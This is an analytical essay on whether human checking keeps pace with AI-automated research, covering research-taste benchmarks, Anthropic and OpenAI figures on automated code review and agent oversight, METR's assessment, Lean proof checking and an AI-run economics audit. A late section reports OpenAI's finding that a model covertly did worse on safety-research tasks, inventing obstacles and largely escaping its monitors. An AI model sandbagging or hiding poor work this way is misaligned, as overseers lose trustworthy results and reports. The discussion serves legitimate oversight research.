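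Jaffe and Sherburn also had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description and the results of earlier runs. Each prediction is a single judgement, like those in TASTE, but the experiment's result shows whether it is right. Models have closed about half of the gap between a naive guess and the best prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by October 2030. They are improving steadily, but much more slowly than at choosing experiments. An outcome to learn from and a chance to correct mistakes both seem to help, and TASTE seems to offer neither.

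### Agreement is not the same as being right

Experts can agree because they share a mistake, as physicists did about the aether. If safety researchers wrongly favoured a popular technique, a model that judged it correctly would lose points on TASTE. The benchmark could therefore show that a model's judgement matches researchers' but not that it is better. Expert opinions don't affect the score on TasteVal, so it can show that experts are wrong.

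The labels in TASTE also depend heavily on a few people. One of the ten researchers supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and all ten came from two organisations. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of each researcher's past grades, the models often relied on simple patterns, such as which techniques that person liked. A model might raise its score this way without becoming better at recognising good research.

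Other tests have the same difficulty in a less obvious form. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with the papers that researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The agents fell well short of the human communities, even when the agents were up to 17 times as numerous. But this test measures how closely the agents followed the field, so an agent that found a better direction would score badly. *TastyBench* (2025) had models judge papers and compared their judgements with how quickly the papers gathered citations. The models of the time didn't show superhuman taste. But a citation is largely another researcher's opinion, so this result doesn't clearly show that AI fails even when an outcome decides.

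Human opinion is an unreliable standard, even when it comes from a committee. Kirgis and colleagues note that in the NeurIPS experiment with two committees, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. On TASTE, most pairs of opinions agreed no better than chance before the team filtered them. These tests therefore show that researchers agree on a minority of clear cases and that models have so far failed to reproduce those preferences reliably, but not that people judge most proposals well.

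Carrying out the proposals would test whether the researchers are right. The fellowship projects that inspired TASTE last four months and can use $15,000 of computing a month. If the new proposals are on the same scale, computing alone would cost up to $3 million for all 50 in the benchmark. AI agents could do much of the engineering, and as proposals become cheaper to carry out, researchers could judge some of them by their results instead of by expert opinion.

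Whoever checks an experiment would still have to decide what counts as a good outcome. Anthropic's alignment researchers avoid this problem by giving their automated researchers only failures that an objective benchmark can measure. A project on how a future model might deceive its developers has no such benchmark, and people could complete it and still disagree about how valuable it was.

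## What is seen inside AI companies

AI companies can't wait until there are better tests of judgement, because their models already produce more code and experiments than staff can check line by line. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures about this work since June 2026, and the evaluator METR has examined Anthropic's claims from inside the company. The figures show much more clearly how writing code and running experiments moved to AI than how checking changed.

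### Code review becomes the slow step

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. By September it wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in October. Part of the rise since May may reflect a change in what Anthropic counted, because its leaders had already put the share at 90% or more when they included scripts and experimental code.

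In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the filing puts the third-quarter figure at over 45 times. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate productivity. They are a better measure of reviewers' workload, since checking every change means reading every line. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck.

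An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change before it can merge. Anthropic also tried the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. These bugs were real, so the result avoids the main objection to planted errors. But Anthropic's engineers had missed them, so Anthropic was again picking cases where people had done badly, as in its next-step test. The result shows that the reviewer adds something to human checking. To find out whether it could replace human checking, Anthropic would also have to try it on bugs that people caught. The essay doesn't give a false-alarm rate, so it's unclear how much extra work the reviewer creates.

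A third is also small compared with the growth in code. Suppose engineers used to let through 12 serious bugs a year and now merge eight times as much code, with the same care and the same number of bugs per line. They would let through 96, and a reviewer that caught a third of those would leave 64. To get back to 12, the reviewer would have to catch 87.5% of the bugs that people miss, or about 98% if engineers merged 45 times as much code.

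The real numbers could be better or worse. Reviewers who are short of time probably take less care than before. But Anthropic says Claude's code is now about as good as its engineers' code and is still improving, and a bug in a tool that one researcher uses for a day may do no harm.

Anthropic also reports that its staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it less and less often. By May 2026 Claude was succeeding at 76% of the tasks that were most open-ended, compared with about 26% half a year before. But another copy of Claude judges these sessions, and counts a session as successful only if Claude clearly did the job without needing corrections. People who check less will also correct less, so lighter checking could account for some of the improvement.

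### Amdahl's law and the pressure to automate checking

Anthropic explains its bottleneck with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. When one part of a process speeds up, the parts that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. Suppose checking takes a share *c* of a research cycle. If checking becomes *k* times faster and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

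1 / [*c*/*k* + (1 − *c*)/*s*]

A ten-day cycle might include two days of checking and eight days of other work. If AI makes the other work 50 times faster, those eight days shrink to about four hours, but checking still takes two days. The whole cycle then takes 2.16 days, which is only 4.6 times faster, and checking takes up 93% of it. If checking also becomes five times faster, the cycle takes 0.56 days, about 18 times faster than the original.

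The 20% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Share of the cycle spent checking | Speed-up if everything else is 50 times faster | Speed-up if checking is also 5 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5 | 26.3 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 17.9 |
| 40% | 2.4 | 10.9 |

Once execution is this fast, a company gains little by making it faster. In the 20% case, speeding up execution 100 times instead of 50 raises the overall speed-up from 4.6 to 4.8 times, while doubling the speed of checking raises it to 8.6 times. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to automate checking soon after they automate execution, whatever they think of AI's judgement.

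AI companies have the same reason to check less as they do to hand checking to AI. A company that checked only one result in five would also cut the two days of checking to 0.4 and speed up its cycle about 18 times. The formula measures only time, so it gives the same speedup whether AI does four fifths of the checking or nobody does.

Limited computing power may weaken this pressure. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies, who considered a scenario in which 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, replaced each employee. The interviews suggested that computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. Suppose that three of the eight days in the example are spent waiting for training runs, and that AI can't shorten the wait. Speeding up the other five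 days of work 50 times makes the cycle only 2.0 times faster, and making checking five times faster too brings that to 2.9. Automating checking is still worthwhile, but it increases the overall speed by less than half, instead of almost quadrupling it as it would without the wait.

Anthropic's staff have trouble keeping up with new projects as well as code. The company says its employees, working with highly capable models, now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than it can pursue. Somebody has to decide which deserve attention, and an automated code reviewer doesn't help with that.

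### What Anthropic measures

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research and development is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), the company will publish such measures regularly.

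For the first measure, Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI. It runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, through levels where AI assists, collaborates and leads, to level 5, where AI works without human involvement. AI leads when it does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude led about 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated in over 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it.

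When Claude leads a task, people by definition only supervise it. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months therefore means that people's role in about a quarter of the work has shrunk to checking it. The scale doesn't measure how carefully they check, so a researcher who studies every log and one who glances at the final chart would both count as supervising.

Claude models also produced the ratings. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July records, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model then assigned the levels. Since the two models come from the same family, they may overestimate Claude's contribution in the same way. A steady bias would distort the trend less than the individual figures. If Anthropic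 rated February and August by the same method, bias alone seems unlikely to explain the rise from less than 1% to 26%.

People review little of this activity. Each week Anthropic's automated systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work for a closer look, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to human review. IT之家 also reports that the systems flag between one and two in every thousand pieces of agent activity. If a piece of activity is roughly a transcript, agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people review about one in every one to two million.

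The flags are for possibly dangerous behaviour by agents, so these figures don't measure how often people check whether an experiment is right. A researcher may read an agent's results closely even if nobody in the oversight team sees the transcript. But the figures do show that, at this volume, people see only the transcripts that AI ranks as most worrying. Because those 50 transcripts aren't a random sample, people can't use them to estimate how many problems the other 99,950 contain.

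### OpenAI's agents and the people who steer them

OpenAI describes a similar division of labour in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It says its AI can now work as a research intern, carrying out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system. Like Anthropic, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

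The amount of work for people to check is growing quickly. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours than its research staff. By mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated over 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce. Much of that output was never meant for a person to read, so the need for checking has probably grown less, but even a fivefold increase would be more than researchers could handle by reading faster.

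In the six months before OpenAI's September post, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Agents have become more independent since the spring, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), an article on the company's November update. In October they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over to agents.

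OpenAI estimates that agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for running and serving finished models. Monitoring is a kind of checking and writing this code is a kind of execution, so the results don't fit a simple sequence in which AI takes over execution first and checking second. Monitoring is relatively easy as checking goes, though, because a failing run often shows obvious signs, such as a sudden jump in the model's error. It is harder to judge whether a run that went smoothly supports the claim behind it.

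OpenAI's success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. In the September analysis, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and people would probably find the excluded tasks the hardest to check too. The rates therefore cover only work whose success is fairly easy to establish, and an agent could do much worse on the excluded tasks without changing the rates.

### What researchers say

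Staff surveys could help show what people still check for themselves, but the published ones have mostly been about speed. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research suggests that a third party should survey or interview staff and leadership instead. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed questions, among other things, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about overall risk.

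OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. This suggests that researchers find agents extremely useful, but the answers don't show how carefully they check the agents' work.

Comments from individual employees bear more directly on who checks experiments. One Anthropic employee says that people have the ideas while models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. The word "evaluate" suggests that AI has already taken over some checking, at least in that person's work. Another employee describes days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. People in that position would struggle to judge a result even if they had time.

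AI may also be replacing informal checks between colleagues. OpenAI says several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance has fallen in 2026 and one team has stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee misses the small favours colleagues used to ask of each other, which made them a little more aware of each other's work. A colleague who helps with a broken experiment sees how it works and may notice a second problem. Neither company reports how often colleagues caught problems this way, so the size of the loss is unknown.

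### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides an outside view of how much AI is speeding up one of them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

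METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence it could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of it.

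METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR also understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, but Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen signs that this could soon change.

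Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other AI developers. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have good reason to believe that METR saw no clear bottleneck, but they can't tell how METR looked for one or whether it considered human review.

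The assessment also shows how slow expert checking can be. Over 11 weeks, METR spent about 28 person-weeks mainly on a single claim, and its staff still didn't fully agree. If Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before, it made as much progress in that time as it would once have made in about 22 weeks.

METR's work changed the picture Anthropic had given the public. In August Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the claim was less certain in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought the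 models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. To find this difference, METR had to interpret Anthropic's numbers rather than just rerun them. It could interpret them only because it had seen the private version.

### How progress can double while review is a bottleneck

METR found no clear bottleneck, although Anthropic had complained about code review in June, before METR arrived. The two may have been considering different things. Anthropic was describing code from across the company, including code for its products, while METR was looking for anything that would keep the models from improving faster. The automated reviewer may also have relieved some of the pressure since June.

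A slow step also doesn't stop a process from accelerating until the process gets close to the limit it sets. If checking takes 20% of a cycle and never gets faster, the cycle can still become almost five times faster. A company that has only doubled its pace could have a real bottleneck in review and still have plenty of room to accelerate.

The two findings are easier to reconcile because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. A program or a language model can grade the answers to such tasks, so researchers trying to improve a model's scores on them can leave much of the checking to the benchmark. Anthropic could double its progress on these tasks even if its staff got no faster at deciding whether a safety result holds or whether an idea deserves a large training run. Chan and Huamani report METR's caution that the acceleration might not extend to messier tasks.

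However, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, algorithmic progress depends on the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra also accounts for researchers finding the easiest improvements first, and her very uncertain estimate is that doubling overall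 progress takes about 10 times the labour. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff suggest about 12.

Combined with Amdahl's law, this estimate gives a rough test of whether people still check as they used to. If researchers now work ten times as fast, any part of the work that hasn't sped up took at most a tenth of their time before. If checking took a fifth of their time, either it has become faster or people now do less of it for each result. If researchers work only four times as fast, which is the bottom of Cotra's range before she allows for harder discoveries, the limit rises to a quarter, and people could still be checking everything as carefully as before.

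If checking has sped up, AI may have taken over part of it, or people may have started to accept results with less scrutiny. Anthropic's index would rise in both cases, as long as the missed mistakes didn't lower benchmark scores. People tend to quickly notice mistakes that do lower them, but a safety test that wrongly clears a model might not affect the index.

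## Three cases of machine checking at scale

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published computer-checked proofs of well over a hundred new mathematical results, AI agents audited the research of two prominent economists, and OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly missed one of its models doing poor work on safety research. Of these three cases, machines could settle the most in mathematics, because a computer can confirm every step of a proof without an expert's opinion.

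### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. A person or an AI first has to translate the theorem and its proof into that language. A small central program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows by a fixed rule of logic from the axioms, the theorem's assumptions or something Lean has already checked. If any step doesn't, Lean rejects the proof. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a step, or can add a new axiom, but readers can run one command that lists every axiom the proof relies on and shows whether it uses "sorry".

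Readers therefore don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. An AI can make thousands of attempts, and a mistake only makes that attempt fail. Once a theorem has a formal statement, Lean can check any proposed proof of it, and developers can train a model on the results for as long as they like. This is close to the ideal case for Wei's law, except that Lean only passes or fails proofs and doesn't grade them.

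### 719 manuscripts and a 15,000-page proof

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all produced by an internal model. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that another 14 had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for research at the frontier of mathematics.

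About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could have problems. Formal proofs offer the most protection against mistakes like the one behind the withdrawals, because Lean rejects an argument broken by a sign error if someone has translated the argument itself. Human review would take far longer. At the 12 hours that Leike allows for reviewing a machine learning paper, one person would need more than four years of full-time work to review 719 manuscripts, and mathematics papers usually take longer.

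OpenAI published the results without waiting for referees. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that OpenAI had consulted an advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study. The group advised it to publish before people had finished checking the results or even understood them all, according to 王 (2026), in *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文*, a Chinese report on a story in *Nature*. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, supported the decision because people would otherwise waste effort on theorems that already had proofs. His argument is strongest for the results with Lean proofs, since a mathematician might abandon a project because of one of the other results and that result might be wrong.

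Machines can also check old proofs. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers, and the human proof that the list of them is complete runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom Math's staff, finished the work in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Specialists had been reading those arguments for decades, so this is strong evidence that machines can find errors in proofs more thoroughly than human referees do.

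### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

After Lean accepts a proof, someone still has to confirm that the formal theorem is the one people wanted to prove, which takes much less reading than checking the proof. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. The results fill 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, but a reader who only wants to know whether Lean proved the right theorems can skip the proofs and compare the formal statements with the original problems. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

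Even a short sentence can be ambiguous. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* tested its tools on the claim that the maximum of *x*e⁻ˣ for *x* ≥ 0 is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so Lean disproved the claim when 0.37 was treated as exact and proved it when 0.37 was treated as rounded. Only the person who made the claim can say which they meant.

A Lean proof can also establish a theorem without showing that the written argument for it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and asked ChatGPT to turn it into Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted the result.

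An AI translating a published proof into Lean keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it, and Lean will accept any valid proof, even one that differs from the original. If the AI fixes errors in the published argument without reporting them, those errors stay in the literature. A project such as Axiom Math's is therefore more useful as a check when it reports what it had to change.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that a solution to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of one function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean version needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code differ in both a bound and how it is derived. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem,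 and they don't say that the written proof is wrong. The differences matter to a mathematician who wants to use the lemma as printed, because Lean hasn't checked that version.

AI can help with this comparison too. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about each of the two passages, it identified the differences in just over three minutes. But they had told it where to look and what they suspected, which made the task much easier. A project by Meta in spring 2026 shows what can happen without such guidance. Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, and it had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations kept the original meaning. In one book, Meta counted 56% of the target statements as translated, but a Lean user who examined those couldn't find one without a fatal error.

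### Why no algorithm can always tell

Better AI will probably reduce such mistakes, but Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can eliminate them for every possible text. Their example starts from an equation

*p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0

where *p* is a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. A textbook defines *N* as the smallest natural number *n* for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₖ. It then sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

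The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if *N* exists. The equation *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n* = 0 always has a solution (*x*₁ = *n*, *x*₂ = 0), so neither *N* nor *r* exists for it. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation therefore sets *N* to 0 and *r* to 1, and Lean accepts a proof about a number that the textbook never defined.

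To avoid this mistake in every case, a translator would have to work out whether *N* exists for any given polynomial. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this when the equation has nine or more unknowns *x*. It would still be impossible with a device that solved Turing's halting problem.

This theorem rules out a translator that always gives the right answer. It doesn't show that ordinary theorems are hard to translate, just as Turing's result doesn't stop programmers from proving that particular programs halt. An AI could also report that it can't decide a case, and there is no reason to think that people could decide the impossible cases either. People are still needed because whoever wrote an ambiguous sentence knows what it was supposed to mean.

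Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is worth proving either. OpenAI left the wider research community to judge the scientific value of its October results. Some are clearly important, such as the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which stunned leading mathematicians, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026). But Bastounis and colleagues quote a September declaration, initiated by 25 Fields Medal winners, which warns that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding and that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could damage mathematics.

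### Formal proofs about the physical world

Experiments are harder to check in this way because their conclusions depend on facts as well as logic. In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) tried to separate the two. Their AI agents answered a scientific question by stating their assumptions and writing a Lean proof that the answer followed. Once Lean accepted the proof, a person read the assumptions and the conclusion and either approved them or sent them back.

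In one task, someone has drawn ten black balls from a box of 50, and the agent has to predict the next ball from what is known about similar boxes. The answer depends on how the share of black balls varies between boxes and on whether the drawn balls go back in. Lean can check the calculation, but not whether its assumptions match the actual box. The other tasks involve the fish in a lake, salt in water as it heats, and a cooling cup of coffee.

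Two agents worked on each of the four tasks, and all eight attempts ended in a correct answer. The proofs were 115 to 428 lines long, and people had to read 16 to 97 of those lines, or about an eighth overall. In seven of the eight attempts, the person had to review the assumptions more than once, which implies they sent back work that Lean had accepted. These are small problems with known methods, so they show that the division of labour is possible but not how much time it would save on real research.

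A Lean proof could show that the two-point gain in school mathematics is statistically significant if the scores vary between seeds in a particular way. It couldn't show that they do vary in that way, or that the worked solutions contained no questions from the benchmark. Somebody would have to check both by examining the data and rerunning the experiment.

### An audit that nobody could audit

Empirical economics has the same difficulty. In late October 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections, the economist Tyler Cowen linked on his blog to an anonymous audit of papers on income and wealth inequality by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman of the University of California, Berkeley. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) describes how the audit worked. One agent based on Claude and another based on ChatGPT tried to replicate the papers' analyses,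 and a third agent checked the results. The auditor reported a number of problems with the analyses but posted only a summary, without data or code, so readers couldn't trace any problem back to the calculation behind it.

Zucman called the post, and especially Cowen's promotion of it, a hit job. He answered that researchers around the world had scrutinised the work for years at conferences and in journals, and that its code and data were public. He also called Cowen a "merchant of doubt" and mentioned his connection to the investor Peter Thiel.

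The remarks about Cowen have no bearing on whether the calculations are right. Years of scrutiny are some evidence that they are, but the errors in the classification of finite simple groups also survived it. Zucman's best point is that the code and data are public. Anyone can use them to test a specific accusation against the papers, while nobody can test the audit in the same way.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. is more hopeful about audits like this one. He expects a "replication revolution", because independently checking published research now takes far less effort. He used Claude to replicate and extend a paper he published in 1999, and found that some of the work still needed expert judgement. But he insists that other people must be able to replicate a replication, and he considers the missing material reason enough to ignore the anonymous audit. Kelkar, a colleague of Saez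 and Zucman at Berkeley, doubts that easier replication will help much when people use it against opponents. He expects an endless stream of papers and counter-audits, and thinks nothing came of this dispute.

Pielke is right that the audit alone gives little reason to believe any particular finding. In Kohler and colleagues' replications of social science papers, the AI was responsible for about half of the discrepancies. The share could be quite different in the anonymous audit, but its readers can't estimate it. The third agent may have removed some mistakes, but it had no answer key either. A discrepancy might also reflect a reasonable difference in method. Estimates of inequality depend on assumptions about income that tax records miss, and someone who makes a different assumption hasn't necessarily found an error.

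Cheap checking also makes it easy to publish selectively. If an AI checker wrongly reports a serious problem in one sound paper out of ten, someone who runs it on 50 sound papers can expect about five false reports and could publish only those. There is no evidence that the anonymous auditor did this, but readers can't rule it out without the auditor's records. Publishing the code and logs would help, and so would running the same agents on papers with planted errors, as the Zurich economists did to test checkers for their 1,000 AI-written papers.

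Even so, the audit might be useful as a list of possible flaws to check. If it describes a flaw precisely enough, an economist can use the public data to check whether the flaw is real, without trusting the auditor.

### When a capable model does poor work

An auditor can publish everything and still mislead readers if the AI didn't make a proper effort. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported this behaviour in its GPT-6 Astra model. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as capabilities research, but only about 10% when OpenAI framed it as safety research. The model didn't disclose that its work was worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially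 no gap between the two framings.

OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right for the model to openly refuse many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI hasn't found the exact cause.

The result separates a model's ability from its effort, which a single test score combines. The score shows what the model can do when it tries under test conditions. How hard it tries on other work also depends on habits it learned in training, and these can vary with how someone describes the task. A company could therefore choose an AI checker for its excellent recall on ordinary papers and get much worse checking on safety research, where a missed error may matter most.

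OpenAI tested coding, which is execution rather than checking, so its finding doesn't show that any model neglects checking. Checking may also raise fewer ethical doubts in a model than building tools to evade monitors. But neglected checking would be harder to notice than unfinished code, which eventually fails to do its job, because a report of "no errors found" looks the same whether the search was careful or careless.

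If a checker with 99% recall lost the same proportion of its performance as Astra did, it would find about 62% of errors. In the earlier example, where 20% of results are flawed and the checker wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, the share of passed results that are flawed would rise from 0.3% to almost 10%.

People would be unlikely to notice such a change from individual cases. Astra failed to complete 84% of the items even when OpenAI framed the work as capabilities research, so one more failure would not look suspicious. The formula that Kirouane and Petrocheilos use for seeds gives a rough estimate of 650 items under each framing for a 90% chance of telling a 10% completion rate from a 16% one. A company would need more if items from the same task tend to fail together. Companies could test checking the same way, by planting identical errors in work that they describe differently and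 comparing how many the AI finds under each description.

### What stood in for an answer key

The mathematical proofs could be checked against the rules of logic, which don't depend on who wrote a proof or who checks it. So OpenAI could publish results that nobody had read and still give good grounds for believing those with Lean proofs. But whether a formal statement matches the original problem can only be checked against what mathematicians meant, and they have to compare the two themselves or trust an AI to do it.

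The agents that audited Saez and Zucman could compare their own results with the published ones. A mismatch doesn't show which analysis is wrong, and a match could mean that both contain the same mistake. OpenAI compared Astra's work under two framings and found that the model could do better. This didn't require knowing how well it could do at its best, but the comparison would miss a model that did equally poor work under both framings.

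Most machine learning experiments are closer to the economics papers than to the proofs, because no set of rules can settle whether a result supports the claim. But while economists can't rerun the American economy to test an estimate of inequality, machine learning researchers can train a model again with a suspected cause removed, such as leaked test questions, and see whether the gain disappears.

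## Whether expert human checkers are becoming scarce

Someone has to suspect that test questions leaked into a model's training data before anyone retrains the model without them. Researchers learn to suspect such problems largely by running experiments that go wrong, and AI now does much of the work of running experiments. Expert checkers could become scarce because companies train fewer of them or because working researchers lose the skill. Even if their numbers hold steady, there could be too few of them if experiments multiply faster than people can check them.

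In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) present an economic model of how expert human checkers could become scarce. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the work people do. They argue that growth will depend less on how much AI can produce than on how much of its output people can verify.

### Two costs and the gap between them

The model compares two costs for every task. The first is the cost of having AI do it:

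cost to automate = *i* / *K*

Here *i* is the difficulty of the task on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K* combines computing power with the knowledge that AI can draw on. A company automates a task when this cost falls below *w*, the pay of a person who could do it. As *K* grows, companies automate more tasks.

The second is the cost of having a person check the result:

cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

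Here *t* is the time until it is known whether the result is right, and *S* is the checker's experience. Experience lowers the cost of a check because experts can often foresee how something will turn out. The company pays for a check only if it costs less than *B*, the verification budget.

Suppose a checker is paid $200 an hour, it takes 10 hours to become clear whether a result is right, and the checker's experience is rated 4. Dividing the 10 hours by the experience rating gives 2.5 hours of checking, which costs $500 and fits a budget of $800. If the rating falls to 2, the check costs $1,000 and the company skips it, although the AI and the task are the same.

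The two thresholds divide work into four regimes.

| | Checking fits the budget | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| A person is cheaper than AI | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that are cheap enough to automate minus the share that are cheap enough to verify. Catalini and colleagues expect it to widen because computing power can grow quickly but human time and experience can't. Companies still have a reason to use AI in the runaway risk zone, where tasks are cheap to automate but expensive to verify, because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the cost when unchecked work fails.

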